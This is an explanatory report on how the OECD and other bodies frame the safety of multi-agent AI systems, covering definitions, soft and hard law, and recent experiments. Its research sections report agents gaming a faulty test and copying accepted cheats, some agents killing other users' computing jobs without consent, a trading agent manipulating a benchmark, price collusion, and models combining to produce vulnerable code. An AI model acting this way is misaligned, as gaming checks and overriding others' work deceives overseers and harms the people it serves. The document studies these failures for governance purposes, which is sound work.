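# How the OECD and other international bodies approach the safety of multi-agent AI systems

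## Multi-agent AI systems and the bodies that discuss their safety

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that communicate, coordinate or adapt to one another, whether one organisation runs them all or several do. Companies already use AI agents to write software, answer customers and negotiate prices, and as more companies do so, their agents will interact more often. Most work on agent safety has focused on making a single agent reliable, but since about 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and other international and national bodies have examined what can go wrong between agents and who should be held responsible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provided an early reference point by sorting these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

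### Agents and systems of agents

An AI agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the research organisation Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes an agent as planning how to make progress on its task, acting through its tools, observing the outcome, and then planning again. A large language model does the planning. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as sending a message or running a program, and feeds the results back to the model. A chatbot that answers a question once and stops isn't an agent in this sense because it has no loop. Chess engines and self-driving cars also work in a loop, but the newer agents are general-purpose, so the same agent can look up a conference, fill in a travel form and deal with the airline.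 An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

Several AI agents form a multi-agent system when each can affect what another does or knows, whether through messages or through a folder or calendar that both can read and change. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a similarly broad definition, covering both closed teams of agents with one task and open systems in which agents have competing objectives. A company can also become part of such a system without planning to, for example when a shop designs its service agent for human customers and a customer uses an AI agent to contact it.

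How an organisation can respond to a failure depends heavily on who runs the agents, and Reid and colleagues build their framework on that distinction. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can inspect, log and switch off all of them. If several organisations bring their agents to a marketplace, each controls only its own agents and has to rely on the marketplace's operator and the rules they all accepted for the rest. On the open internet there may be no common rules, and an agent may be unable to tell whom its counterpart works for, or even whether the counterpart is an agent or a person.

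### A purchase between two companies

Suppose a company uses an AI purchasing agent to buy server hardware, with a spending limit of $20,000. The agent negotiates with a supplier's sales agent in an online marketplace. Before making an offer, the purchasing agent asks a market-data firm's agent what similar servers have sold for. The sales agent gets a delivery date from a freight company's agent. The deal now involves four agents, each acting for a different organisation.

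The core of this case comes from Reid and colleagues. In their version, the negotiation lasts several days. During that time, someone at the buying company notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. But the purchasing agent checked its authority only once, at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The sales agent has done nothing wrong, and the supplier may already be setting stock aside.

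The table sets out what each party could have done about it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What it can undo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying company | The purchasing agent's instructions, messages and logs | The purchasing agent, until it commits | Nothing alone; it needs the supplier's consent, the marketplace's dispute process or a court |
| Supplier | The sales agent's instructions, messages and logs | The sales agent, until it commits | Nothing alone, for the same reason |
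| Market-data firm and freight company | The requests that reached their own agents, and the answers | Their own agents' services | Nothing in the main deal |
| Marketplace operator | Traffic on its platform, but not the inner workings of the companies' agents | Accounts and transactions, where its rules allow | The deal, where its rules include a cooling-off period or a dispute process |

The buying company could have prevented this failure by making its agent confirm the limit just before committing. A cooling-off period would also have helped, but only the marketplace can provide one.

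Other failures are harder to attribute to anyone. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labeled "deadline" can mean different things to different companies' agents. If the freight agent gives the date the servers leave the warehouse, and the purchasing agent reads it as the date they arrive, each company's log will show an agent doing its job properly. Someone would have to compare the logs to find the mistake, and by default nobody is able to.

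Deals negotiated by AI agents on both sides were still rare in mid-2026. Pactum supplies agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but Reid and colleagues report that people still negotiated for the suppliers. The companies Reid's team consulted seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, except in software development, where one coding agent may hand parts of a job to several others. Much of what official bodies have written about dealings between companies' agents is therefore preparation for a situation that has only begun to arise.

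### Papers, recommendations, codes, standards and laws

These bodies publish documents of very different weight, and it is easy to mistake a discussion paper for a rule.

Working papers and commissioned studies don't commit anyone to their conclusions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article accompanying the report by its expert group on agentic AI, carried a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own and not necessarily the official views of the OECD or its members. The Australian government attached a similar notice to the study by Reid and colleagues, which makes no policy recommendations. Such papers matter because officials borrow their vocabulary and sometimes their proposals.

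Like all OECD Recommendations, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a political commitment that governments are expected to do their best to carry out, but it is not legally binding. The OECD's Council can also adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that did not abstain.

Codes give companies more detailed guidance than statements of principles. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI is voluntary. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is also voluntary, but it is more closely tied to law. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as guidance on how model providers can meet duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes. A provider that refuses to sign the code still has those duties. Lawyers call principles, codes and guidance "soft law" when states or firms are supposed to follow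 them but cannot be penalised for ignoring them.

A technical standard is a specification agreed by an expert committee, such as a message format or a test procedure. Adopting one is voluntary, but a contract or a law can give firms a reason to do so. EU law, for example, presumes that a product meets a legal requirement if its provider follows the matching "harmonised" standard, which is one that the European Commission has requested and accepted.

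Laws bind everyone within their scope, and regulators or courts can punish a breach. But after a law is passed, some of its duties may not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

In November 2023, the OECD's Council revised its definition of an "AI system", and the definition in the AI Act of June 2024 matches it almost word for word. Wording from a non-binding OECD text therefore helps determine which products a binding law covers. This is one reason to pay attention to what the OECD now writes about agents.

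### The bodies and the limits of their rules

The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries whose governments compare policies and agree on common standards. It has no power to regulate companies. Its AI Recommendation contains five principles for trustworthy AI and five recommendations for national policy. A 2024 revision added a call for mechanisms to override, repair or shut down an AI system that risks causing undue harm. None of the principles mentions AI systems that interact with one another. The closest passage concerns managing risk through co-operation between "AI actors", the OECD's term for the people and organisations involved.

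The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) started in 2020 as a separate club of governments with fifteen founding members. It joined forces with the OECD in July 2024, when the combined partnership had 44 members according to the announcement by the OECD (2024). It has since grown to 46 countries and the European Union, as the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* records. Eight of the countries are outside the OECD, among them India, Brazil and Singapore. China belongs to neither body. GPAI's plenary meets twice a year to endorse policy papers and approve a work programme, and more than 500 experts advise it. Its output is soft law at most. (EU lawyers, confusingly, use the same four letters for "general-purpose AI".)

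In 2023, the G7's Hiroshima process produced a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. JD Supra's *AI Watch*, a tracker of AI regulation, lists both texts among the initiatives to which the OECD's principles contributed. The OECD also runs a voluntary questionnaire in which companies report how they apply the code.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is an independent nonprofit that grew out of a steering committee under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates, the committee formed in May 2024 and the association was incorporated that November. IASEAI held its first conference at the OECD's headquarters in Paris in February 2025. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, as the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reports. Despite the venue,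 a statement from an IASEAI conference has no standing in the OECD.

National AI safety institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Ten of them, from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, belong to a network formed in 2024. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In 2026 it finished its first joint guidance, which the British institute, AISI, describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. The members plan to focus particularly on agents next. The Australian institute's first publication, according to the Department of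 Industry, Science and Resources, was the study of multi-agent systems by Reid and colleagues.

Standards bodies include international, European and national organisations. ISO and IEC are international organisations that write standards through committees of national delegates, and they work on AI jointly. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC do the equivalent work, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting the harmonised standards for the AI Act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, 2026) includes those standards among the things an agent's provider has to plan for, together with EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a federal agency, but its guidelines are voluntary. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*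 (2026) supports industry-led standards and funds research on how agents can prove their identity to people and to other agents. Governments also have commercial reasons to want their own standards adopted, and the initiative's page lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim.

Only legislators can create general duties for companies and back them with penalties, and the AI Act is the most prominent example for AI.

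Most of these rules and tests examine one model, one system or one provider at a time, but the harm in a multi-agent system may arise between several. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act tacitly assumes that one can draw a boundary around an AI system at deployment, expect its risks to stay fairly stable, and divide responsibility among clearly defined roles. In the server purchase, all four companies could meet every duty for their own agents without anyone having checked how the four agents behave together. *Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that the Act's distinction between the "provider", who supplies a system, and the "deployer", who uses it, collapses once agents combine. That seems too strong for the purchase, where it would be easy to name each agent's provider and deployer, but no one is responsible for the combination. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing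 Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a workshop at IASEAI's 2026 conference, argues more broadly that current frameworks are not equipped for risks between different actors' systems. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem. Reid and colleagues observe that a flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, and that it is routine because the International Civil Aviation Organization sets a common framework. Companies' agents have no equivalent, and according to Reid and colleagues, no institution is clearly responsible for even the narrower job of making different vendors' identity systems work together.

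## Reports and experiments on why safe agents can form an unsafe system

Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks* states, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Hammond and colleagues similarly argue that testing AI systems one at a time misses a class of risks. Two agents can each serve their principals faithfully and still exhaust a resource that both principals need. Errors too small to matter in one agent can build up as work passes from one agent to the next.

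### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents share a goal.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on different driving rules. One copy learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Either rule works well if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. Hammond and colleagues expect such failures to become rarer as agents get better at communicating.

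Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The definition covers any outcome where one agent could have done better without making the others worse off, so overfishing counts as well as war. GovSim tests for this kind of conflict by having language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Researchers tested 15 models, and even the most advanced ones kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Greater capability may not help, because it also makes an agent better at pursuing its own side's interests.

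Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as cooperation between competing sellers. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted software that adjusts prices in response to competitors and other data. Margins rose by 28% where two stations competed, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Such software can collude without being programmed to. Economists call it tacit collusion when agents keep prices high by reacting to one another without any agreement, and Hammond and colleagues warn that existing law may not cover it. The petrol software was much simpler than today's AI agents, but this is still some of the best evidence in the report because it comes from a real market.

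### Seven risk factors

A risk factor is a condition that makes a failure more likely, whatever the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues list seven, which they say overlap.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example from Hammond and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something relevant that another doesn't | A trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
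| Network effects | The pattern of links between agents changes how the whole group behaves | A single doctored image can spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents |
| Selection pressures | Training, or users' choices, favour agents with harmful traits | When later generations of agents inherited successful strategies, cooperation among GPT-4 agents declined from about 70%, while Claude agents stayed at 80–90% |
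| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops | In the "flash crash" of 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes; trading algorithms contributed, though later studies found that they did not cause it |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or they make promises that nobody can call off | The Soviet Perimeter system was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated |
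| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has | Hypothetical: separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the links between agents, or combine several agents | A capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few produced vulnerable code together in 43% of attempts; neither managed 3% alone |

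Some of these examples are much stronger evidence than others. The Perimeter system involved no AI in the modern sense, and the flash crash happened long before language models could trade. Hammond and colleagues know of no case of emergent agency among advanced AI agents and call their own discussion of it speculative. They also acknowledge that most of the risks in their report have not yet emerged.

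Hammond and colleagues base their governance recommendations on the view that companies won't fix these problems unaided, since each would pay for a benefit that mostly goes to others. They want governments to fund research and help rival developers test their agents together, perhaps through the national AI safety institutes. They also want records of which products depend on which models, so that people can see where one fault would affect many users at once. Their proposals for shared infrastructure include ways to undo an agent's actions and agent identifiers, which are records that show which agent others are dealing with and who is responsible for it. Companies will probably build the parts that earn money, such as communication protocols, but Hammond and colleagues expect them to neglect tools for reporting incidents, so governments may have to pay for some of those.

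They cite stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, as an example of restrictions, but leave open what the equivalent for AI agents should be. They also see two gaps in liability law. Courts have little case law on what a developer or user should have expected an agent to do, and when several agents contribute to a harm, it may be unclear how to divide the blame. The existing doctrine of joint and several liability would help with the second problem by letting a victim recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, but only after a court has decided who is responsible for each agent. The last recommendation is to build systems that fail gradually, so that one breakdown doesn't set off many others. These proposals need more research before they could be written into law.

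### Fifty agents in a chain

Suppose that fifty agents work on a task one after another, each gets its step right 99% of the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60.5%. At least one agent therefore fails in roughly 40% of runs, even though each would score about 99% if tested alone. For the whole chain to succeed 99% of the time, each agent could fail only about once in 5,000 steps.

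The chain's success rate depends heavily on whether the agents fail independently. A chain of fifty agents that each fail on 1% of tasks would succeed 99% of the time if they all failed on the same tasks, but only 50% of the time if their failures never overlapped. Agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so sharing a model can make a chain more reliable.

A shared model is a problem when agents are supposed to catch one another's mistakes. If a second agent checks every step, never spoils correct work, and catches nine errors in ten, the failure rate per step drops to 0.1% and the chain succeeds 95% of the time. But a checker that runs on the same model may share the first agent's blind spots. If it catches only two errors in ten, the chain succeeds just 67% of the time. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also includes "shared blind spots and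 repeated mistakes" in its published list of failures.

Agents that tend to make the same choice can also waste capacity. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services. A group could finish all eight of its jobs if at least six requests went to one service and at least two to the other. In some groups, all nine agents received the same random number as an input, while in others each agent received a different one. In two of the models tested, agents picked each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, so a test of one agent at a time would have found almost no difference, but the groups with different numbers got much more done.

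The chain calculation also assumes that a mistake stays where it happened. Hammond's team had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and checked after each rewrite how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% each time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, so the rate means little now. But each rewrite started from the errors of the one before and could not recover the lost information.

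### What the International AI Safety Report calls uncertain

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) is the closest thing governments have to a common scientific assessment. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the OECD, nominated experts to advise on it. It reviews research but does not recommend policies.

The International AI Safety Report covers interacting agents only briefly. It has separate sections on eight risks, including cyberattacks, loss of control and effects on jobs, but none on interaction between agents. In discussing the reliability of agents, Bengio and colleagues note concerns about collusion and correlated failures, "but empirical evidence remains limited". More generally, they describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed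 to serious harm if they wait.

That was in February 2026. Three sets of experiments from October and November have since supplied some of the missing evidence.

### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents pick up cheating from one another. Each programming problem the agents received included a faulty test that every correct program failed. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session in each round as one agent. The agents ran on six commercial models, with about 16,000 of them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

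When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of teammates' submissions from the previous round. The system automatically labeled each entry "accepted" if the code had passed the tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, rather than to being in a team. Lone agents that read the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without the sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

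Catching the cheats gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record cheated anyway. One likely reason is that every honest solution had failed, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed. When Vaid added a line saying an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The timing of warnings also made a large difference. After an honest agent warned the team in its chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

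The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater and no labels. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but with warnings from honest agents it was only 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation (70%, against 32% for those who hadn't). A fresh agent working only from the first agent's notes was barely affected. The habit seems to depend on what is still in the conversation, which a system's operator can control fairly easily.

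Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. It reported the faulty test all 84 times it was shown an accepted cheat. This gives only limited reassurance about Claude models in general, because in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team of agents may take less care than a single agent running on the same model. In their main task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because treating each patient cost $4,000 and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The experiment therefore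 measured which goal the agents gave up. Each team had eight coders and a project manager that split the work into eight parts.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable Anthropic model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others fell short by 12 to 17, so the gap did not consistently grow with capability. A company could not have predicted the team's shortfall on one task from a single agent's good score or from a good team result on the other task.

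Srinivasan and colleagues explain most of the sepsis gap by diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. The coders kept to their own parts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage across models from 24 points to 4. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. A Claude model labelled the transcripts.

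A group chat helped only some teams. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Such review is supposed to catch problems that build up over a long chain of agents.

A combination of two measures worked best. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. It also nearly closed the gap on the recommender for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind. The safety lead seems to work by getting somebody to test the finished program. The specification didn't increase testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts. In a further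 set of ten consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect on teams running Claude Opus 4.1. These results all come from Claude models, so they may not hold for others.

### Agents that serve different people

Every agent in those two studies worked for the same operator. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each user a separate agent, which is closer to the situation that worries governments. The agents had to share something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging software changes before a deadline. The researchers built 77 scenarios and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served all the users.

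On average, the coordinator did better than the teams in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, teams sharing a computing budget achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. In the merge queue, teams achieved 81% and the coordinator 92%. In the clinic, teams found a timely appointment for the urgent patient and rebooked the patient they displaced in about 70% of cases, compared with 84% for the coordinator. For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

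Open rivalry explains only part of this. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In group orders, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it often had not entered that agent's working context by the time the agent paid. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages.

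GPT and Qwen agents also killed or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so a group can score well even when some users are treated unfairly.

Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, but none that worked in all of them. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's success rate to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. For group orders, they reran episodes that had failed. Allowing only one lead agent to check out worked about as well as a plain rerun. With a software check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

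### From the laboratory to deployed agents

None of these studies estimates how often such failures happen in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. Srinivasan and colleagues chose goals that no agent could meet at the same time, and Paliskara and colleagues built their scenarios so that users' requests would compete. These are sensible ways to study what causes failures, but they make failures more common than they would be in a typical company, which might also have human reviewers or better tests.

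The particular numbers are unlikely to carry over to other models or tasks. Mythos Preview's gap was 59 points on one task and 3 on another, which is a reason not to quote a general "multi-agent penalty". It seems safer to generalise only that an agent's behaviour when tested alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group. That result held in all three studies, which had different tasks and research teams, although Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception in Vaid's.

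Results could also be worse in deployment than in the laboratory, since the three studies included no outside attackers and most runs were short. Paliskara and colleagues cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case where interacting agents have already done serious harm.

A sceptic could reply that these are familiar failures happening faster. People copy colleagues who get away with breaking rules, and Vaid draws on decades of research on that behaviour to explain the cheating. Srinivasan and colleagues take the idea of diffusion of responsibility from 1960s studies of human bystanders and compare their teams with the organisation behind the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Hammond and colleagues write that their risk factors are not specific to AI. On this view, regulators need few new ideas and can require firms to put someone in charge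 of safety, audit the results and install automatic stops, as stock exchanges already do.

The sceptic is mostly right about the kinds of failure, and the success of the safety lead suggests that some old remedies also work for agents. But speed matters if agents can do their damage before a person has read the first alert. A company can also run thousands of agents on one model, all with the same blind spot, whereas human employees differ at least somewhat in what they overlook. That may be part of why peer review, a standard safeguard among people, did so little for the teams of identical agents. A safety lead also has to be appointed, and nobody has the power to do that across the four companies in the server purchase, though the marketplace operator could come close by writing such a role into its rules.

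## How the OECD defines AI agents and agentic AI

A government that wants rules for groups of AI agents has to specify which systems the rules cover, but official bodies use "agentic AI" to mean different things. The OECD tried to clarify the terminology in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a February 2026 working paper.

Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto, of the OECD's division for AI and emerging digital technologies, wrote the paper with the organisation's expert group on agentic AI. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, the OECD presented the work in November 2025 at the plenary of the Global Partnership on AI and at a workshop with more than 190 experts. The article also reports that sixteen national delegations gave input, including those of Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, which are not OECD members,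 and that contributors included Stuart Russell and IBM's Francesca Rossi. This wide consultation makes governments more likely to use the paper's wording in their own documents, although the paper does not bind them.

### How often each element appears

Aranda and Sugimoto started from the OECD's definition of an AI system, which describes a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, in pursuit of some objective. Those outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment, and systems vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. Aranda and Sugimoto recorded which of the definition's seven elements appear in definitions of AI agents from 18 sources.

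All 18 definitions include objectives and outputs, and the outputs are usually actions. Most include autonomy. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference are common, although many definitions only imply inference. Input appears least often, and PPC Land reports that only 4 of the 18 mention it.

The low count for input probably means people take it for granted, since no program can respond to its surroundings without it. But messages from other agents are also input, and many problems between agents enter through them. The freight agent's ambiguous date reached the purchasing agent as input, as did the cheats that agents accepted in Vaid's experiments. Counting the features that definitions mention is a good way to learn how people use a word, but it doesn't show which features cause harm.

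### Several coordinated agents

According to the OECD, AI agents "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy". They use tools as needed to reach particular goals, and they adapt as their inputs and circumstances change. The term "agentic AI" "generally refers to" a system in which several AI agents co-ordinate their work. Such a system can break a large task into parts, delegate them, and keep working towards a complex goal over a long period. The OECD also associates agentic AI with less predictable environments and very little human supervision.

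The presence of several coordinated agents therefore distinguishes agentic AI from an AI agent. The other features are matters of degree, and a single agent can have all of them. A coding agent that works alone and unsupervised for two days on an open-ended problem would still be an AI agent in the OECD's terms. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, because the OECD is describing how people mostly use the term, not setting a test. None of the seven elements concerns the number of agents, so they don't support the distinction.

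PPC Land reports that the paper also describes agents criticising one another's reasoning as part of how agentic systems reach an answer. This description doesn't show that the design works, and in experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, having agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

The OECD's term "agentic AI" is narrower than "multi-agent system" because its agents collaborate on a shared objective. In the server purchase, four agents deal with one another, but the buyer wants a low price, the supplier wants a high one, and nobody coordinates them. On a natural reading, the purchase involves a multi-agent system but not agentic AI. Of the failures Hammond and colleagues describe, the term best fits miscoordination within one organisation's team of agents, because conflict and collusion usually involve agents whose principals have separate interests.

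### Four levels of autonomy

The paper distinguishes autonomy, a system's capacity to act without direct human involvement, from agency, the capacity to form goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt a strategy. A thermostat has autonomy but no agency. The purchasing agent has a lot of autonomy if it can close a deal alone, but not much agency, since the company chose both the goal and the spending limit. It would show signs of agency if it concluded that leasing would suit the company better and began negotiating a lease without being asked.

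The paper then describes four levels of "action autonomy", based on a person's role in each action. The table applies them to the purchasing agent, including when someone cuts its limit from $20,000 to $10,000.

| Level | Who decides | What the purchasing agent does | What happens after the limit changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | The system recommends, and only a person can decide to act | Reports the best offer to an employee, who places the order or doesn't | The employee can turn the offer down, if they know the new limit |
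| Low | The system proposes an action and proceeds only if a person approves | Drafts the order and waits | The approver can refuse, if the request shows the current limit |
| Medium | The system acts unless a person stops it | Announces that it will accept the offer in an hour, then accepts | The deal closes unless somebody notices within the hour |
| High | The system acts without human involvement | Accepts the offer | The deal closes above the limit, as in the case that Reid and colleagues describe |

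An agent can have different levels for different tasks. The company could let it ask for quotes freely but require approval for any order. The medium level also offers less protection as agents get faster, because a person has little chance to step in if the whole negotiation takes two seconds.

The levels are less useful for a multi-agent system because each describes one agent and the people supervising it. Even if all four companies required human approval for every commitment, the misread delivery date could still go unnoticed, because each employee would see a reasonable request from their own company's agent.

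### Agents among people and institutions

The paper calls agentic AI a "socio-technical paradigm", meaning that these systems operate among people, institutions and other AI agents, and that much of their value comes from those interactions. To coordinate and negotiate, they need advanced reasoning, infrastructure and reliable ways of communicating. The paper mentions two agent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A), which are shared technical formats that connect agents to tools or to one another. It also cites the researchers Virginia Dignum and Frank Dignum, who think the true benefit of agentic AI would be in contributing to a social context, not simply in maximising an outcome. An agent would then have to follow social norms as well as instructions.

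If the OECD is right, testing an agent in isolation isn't enough. Someone assessing the purchasing agent would also need to find out how employees change the spending limit, how soon a change reaches the agent, whether the marketplace allows a buyer to cancel, and how the agent responds when a counterpart sends misleading figures. The experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues support this view, because naming one agent as safety lead changed a team's results while the underlying model stayed the same. But the OECD paper contains no test procedure, and the term "socio-technical" doesn't limit what an assessor should examine. Someone still has to decide where the system ends, which is especially hard when several companies own the parts.

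The paper cites Moltbook, a decentralised social network for AI agents that humans are "welcome to observe", as an early demonstration of large numbers of agents interacting. The example fits the paper's definition of agentic AI poorly, because a decentralised network is not a coordinated team.

### Work left for later

The paper proposes no rules. It is the first project in a larger OECD programme and leaves much of what a regulator would need to later work. That work includes a clearer account of how agentic systems are put together, and research on accountability, explainability and transparency. It also includes typologies that would sort systems by features such as domain, autonomy, adaptiveness and access to tools. Aranda and Sugimoto would also like countries to track comparable indicators, such as job adverts, investment and reported incidents. A later OECD paper, *Agentic AI in organisations*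 (2026), adds interviews with practitioners.

The proposed typologies do not distinguish agents by who runs them, though this would be easy to add. That distinction is central to the framework by Reid and colleagues.

The paper's figures on uptake provide little information about multi-agent systems. Between early 2023 and mid-2025, the number of projects using agentic frameworks on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, grew by 920%, but many of these may be experiments that nobody uses at work. In a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about half of respondents used AI agents or planned to, while 38% had no plans to adopt them. More than 80% were concerned about security and privacy, and a similar share about accuracy. The survey defined agents as autonomous software that needs little or no human intervention, so its results don't distinguish respondents who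 used one agent from those who used many.

### Objections to official definitions

*Mind The Gap* compares eleven texts, some of them official, with developers' own documentation, and concludes that official definitions confuse a model's capability with the system built around it. The G7, for example, singles out "the most advanced foundation models" in its texts. But an older model could do real damage if it runs in a loop and can change a live database, whereas even a very capable model can't act on anything if it only writes text.

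The survey makes this criticism of the G7's texts and the OECD Recommendation behind them, but doesn't examine the February paper. The criticism of the G7's wording is fair, but it is weaker against the Recommendation, whose definition of an AI system doesn't depend on how advanced the model is. It hardly applies to the February paper, which defines an agent by what the whole system does, including its use of tools. *Mind The Gap* also attributes bad definitions to drafting without computer scientists, but that can't be true of the February paper, because Russell and Rossi contributed to it.

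Another objection in the same survey fits the OECD better. It criticises the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Commission for reserving "agentic AI" for systems of several agents, when a single agent with powerful tools can be just as harmful. The OECD draws nearly the same line, but this is a minor problem in a descriptive paper because the OECD also has a term for the single agent. *Mind The Gap* goes too far, however, in arguing that the capacity for harm depends on tools and the loop, and not on how many models take part. In the sepsis experiment, teams running Mythos Preview did far worse than a single agent running the same model, so the number of agents can matter a lot for risk even though it is a poor test of whether something is an agent.

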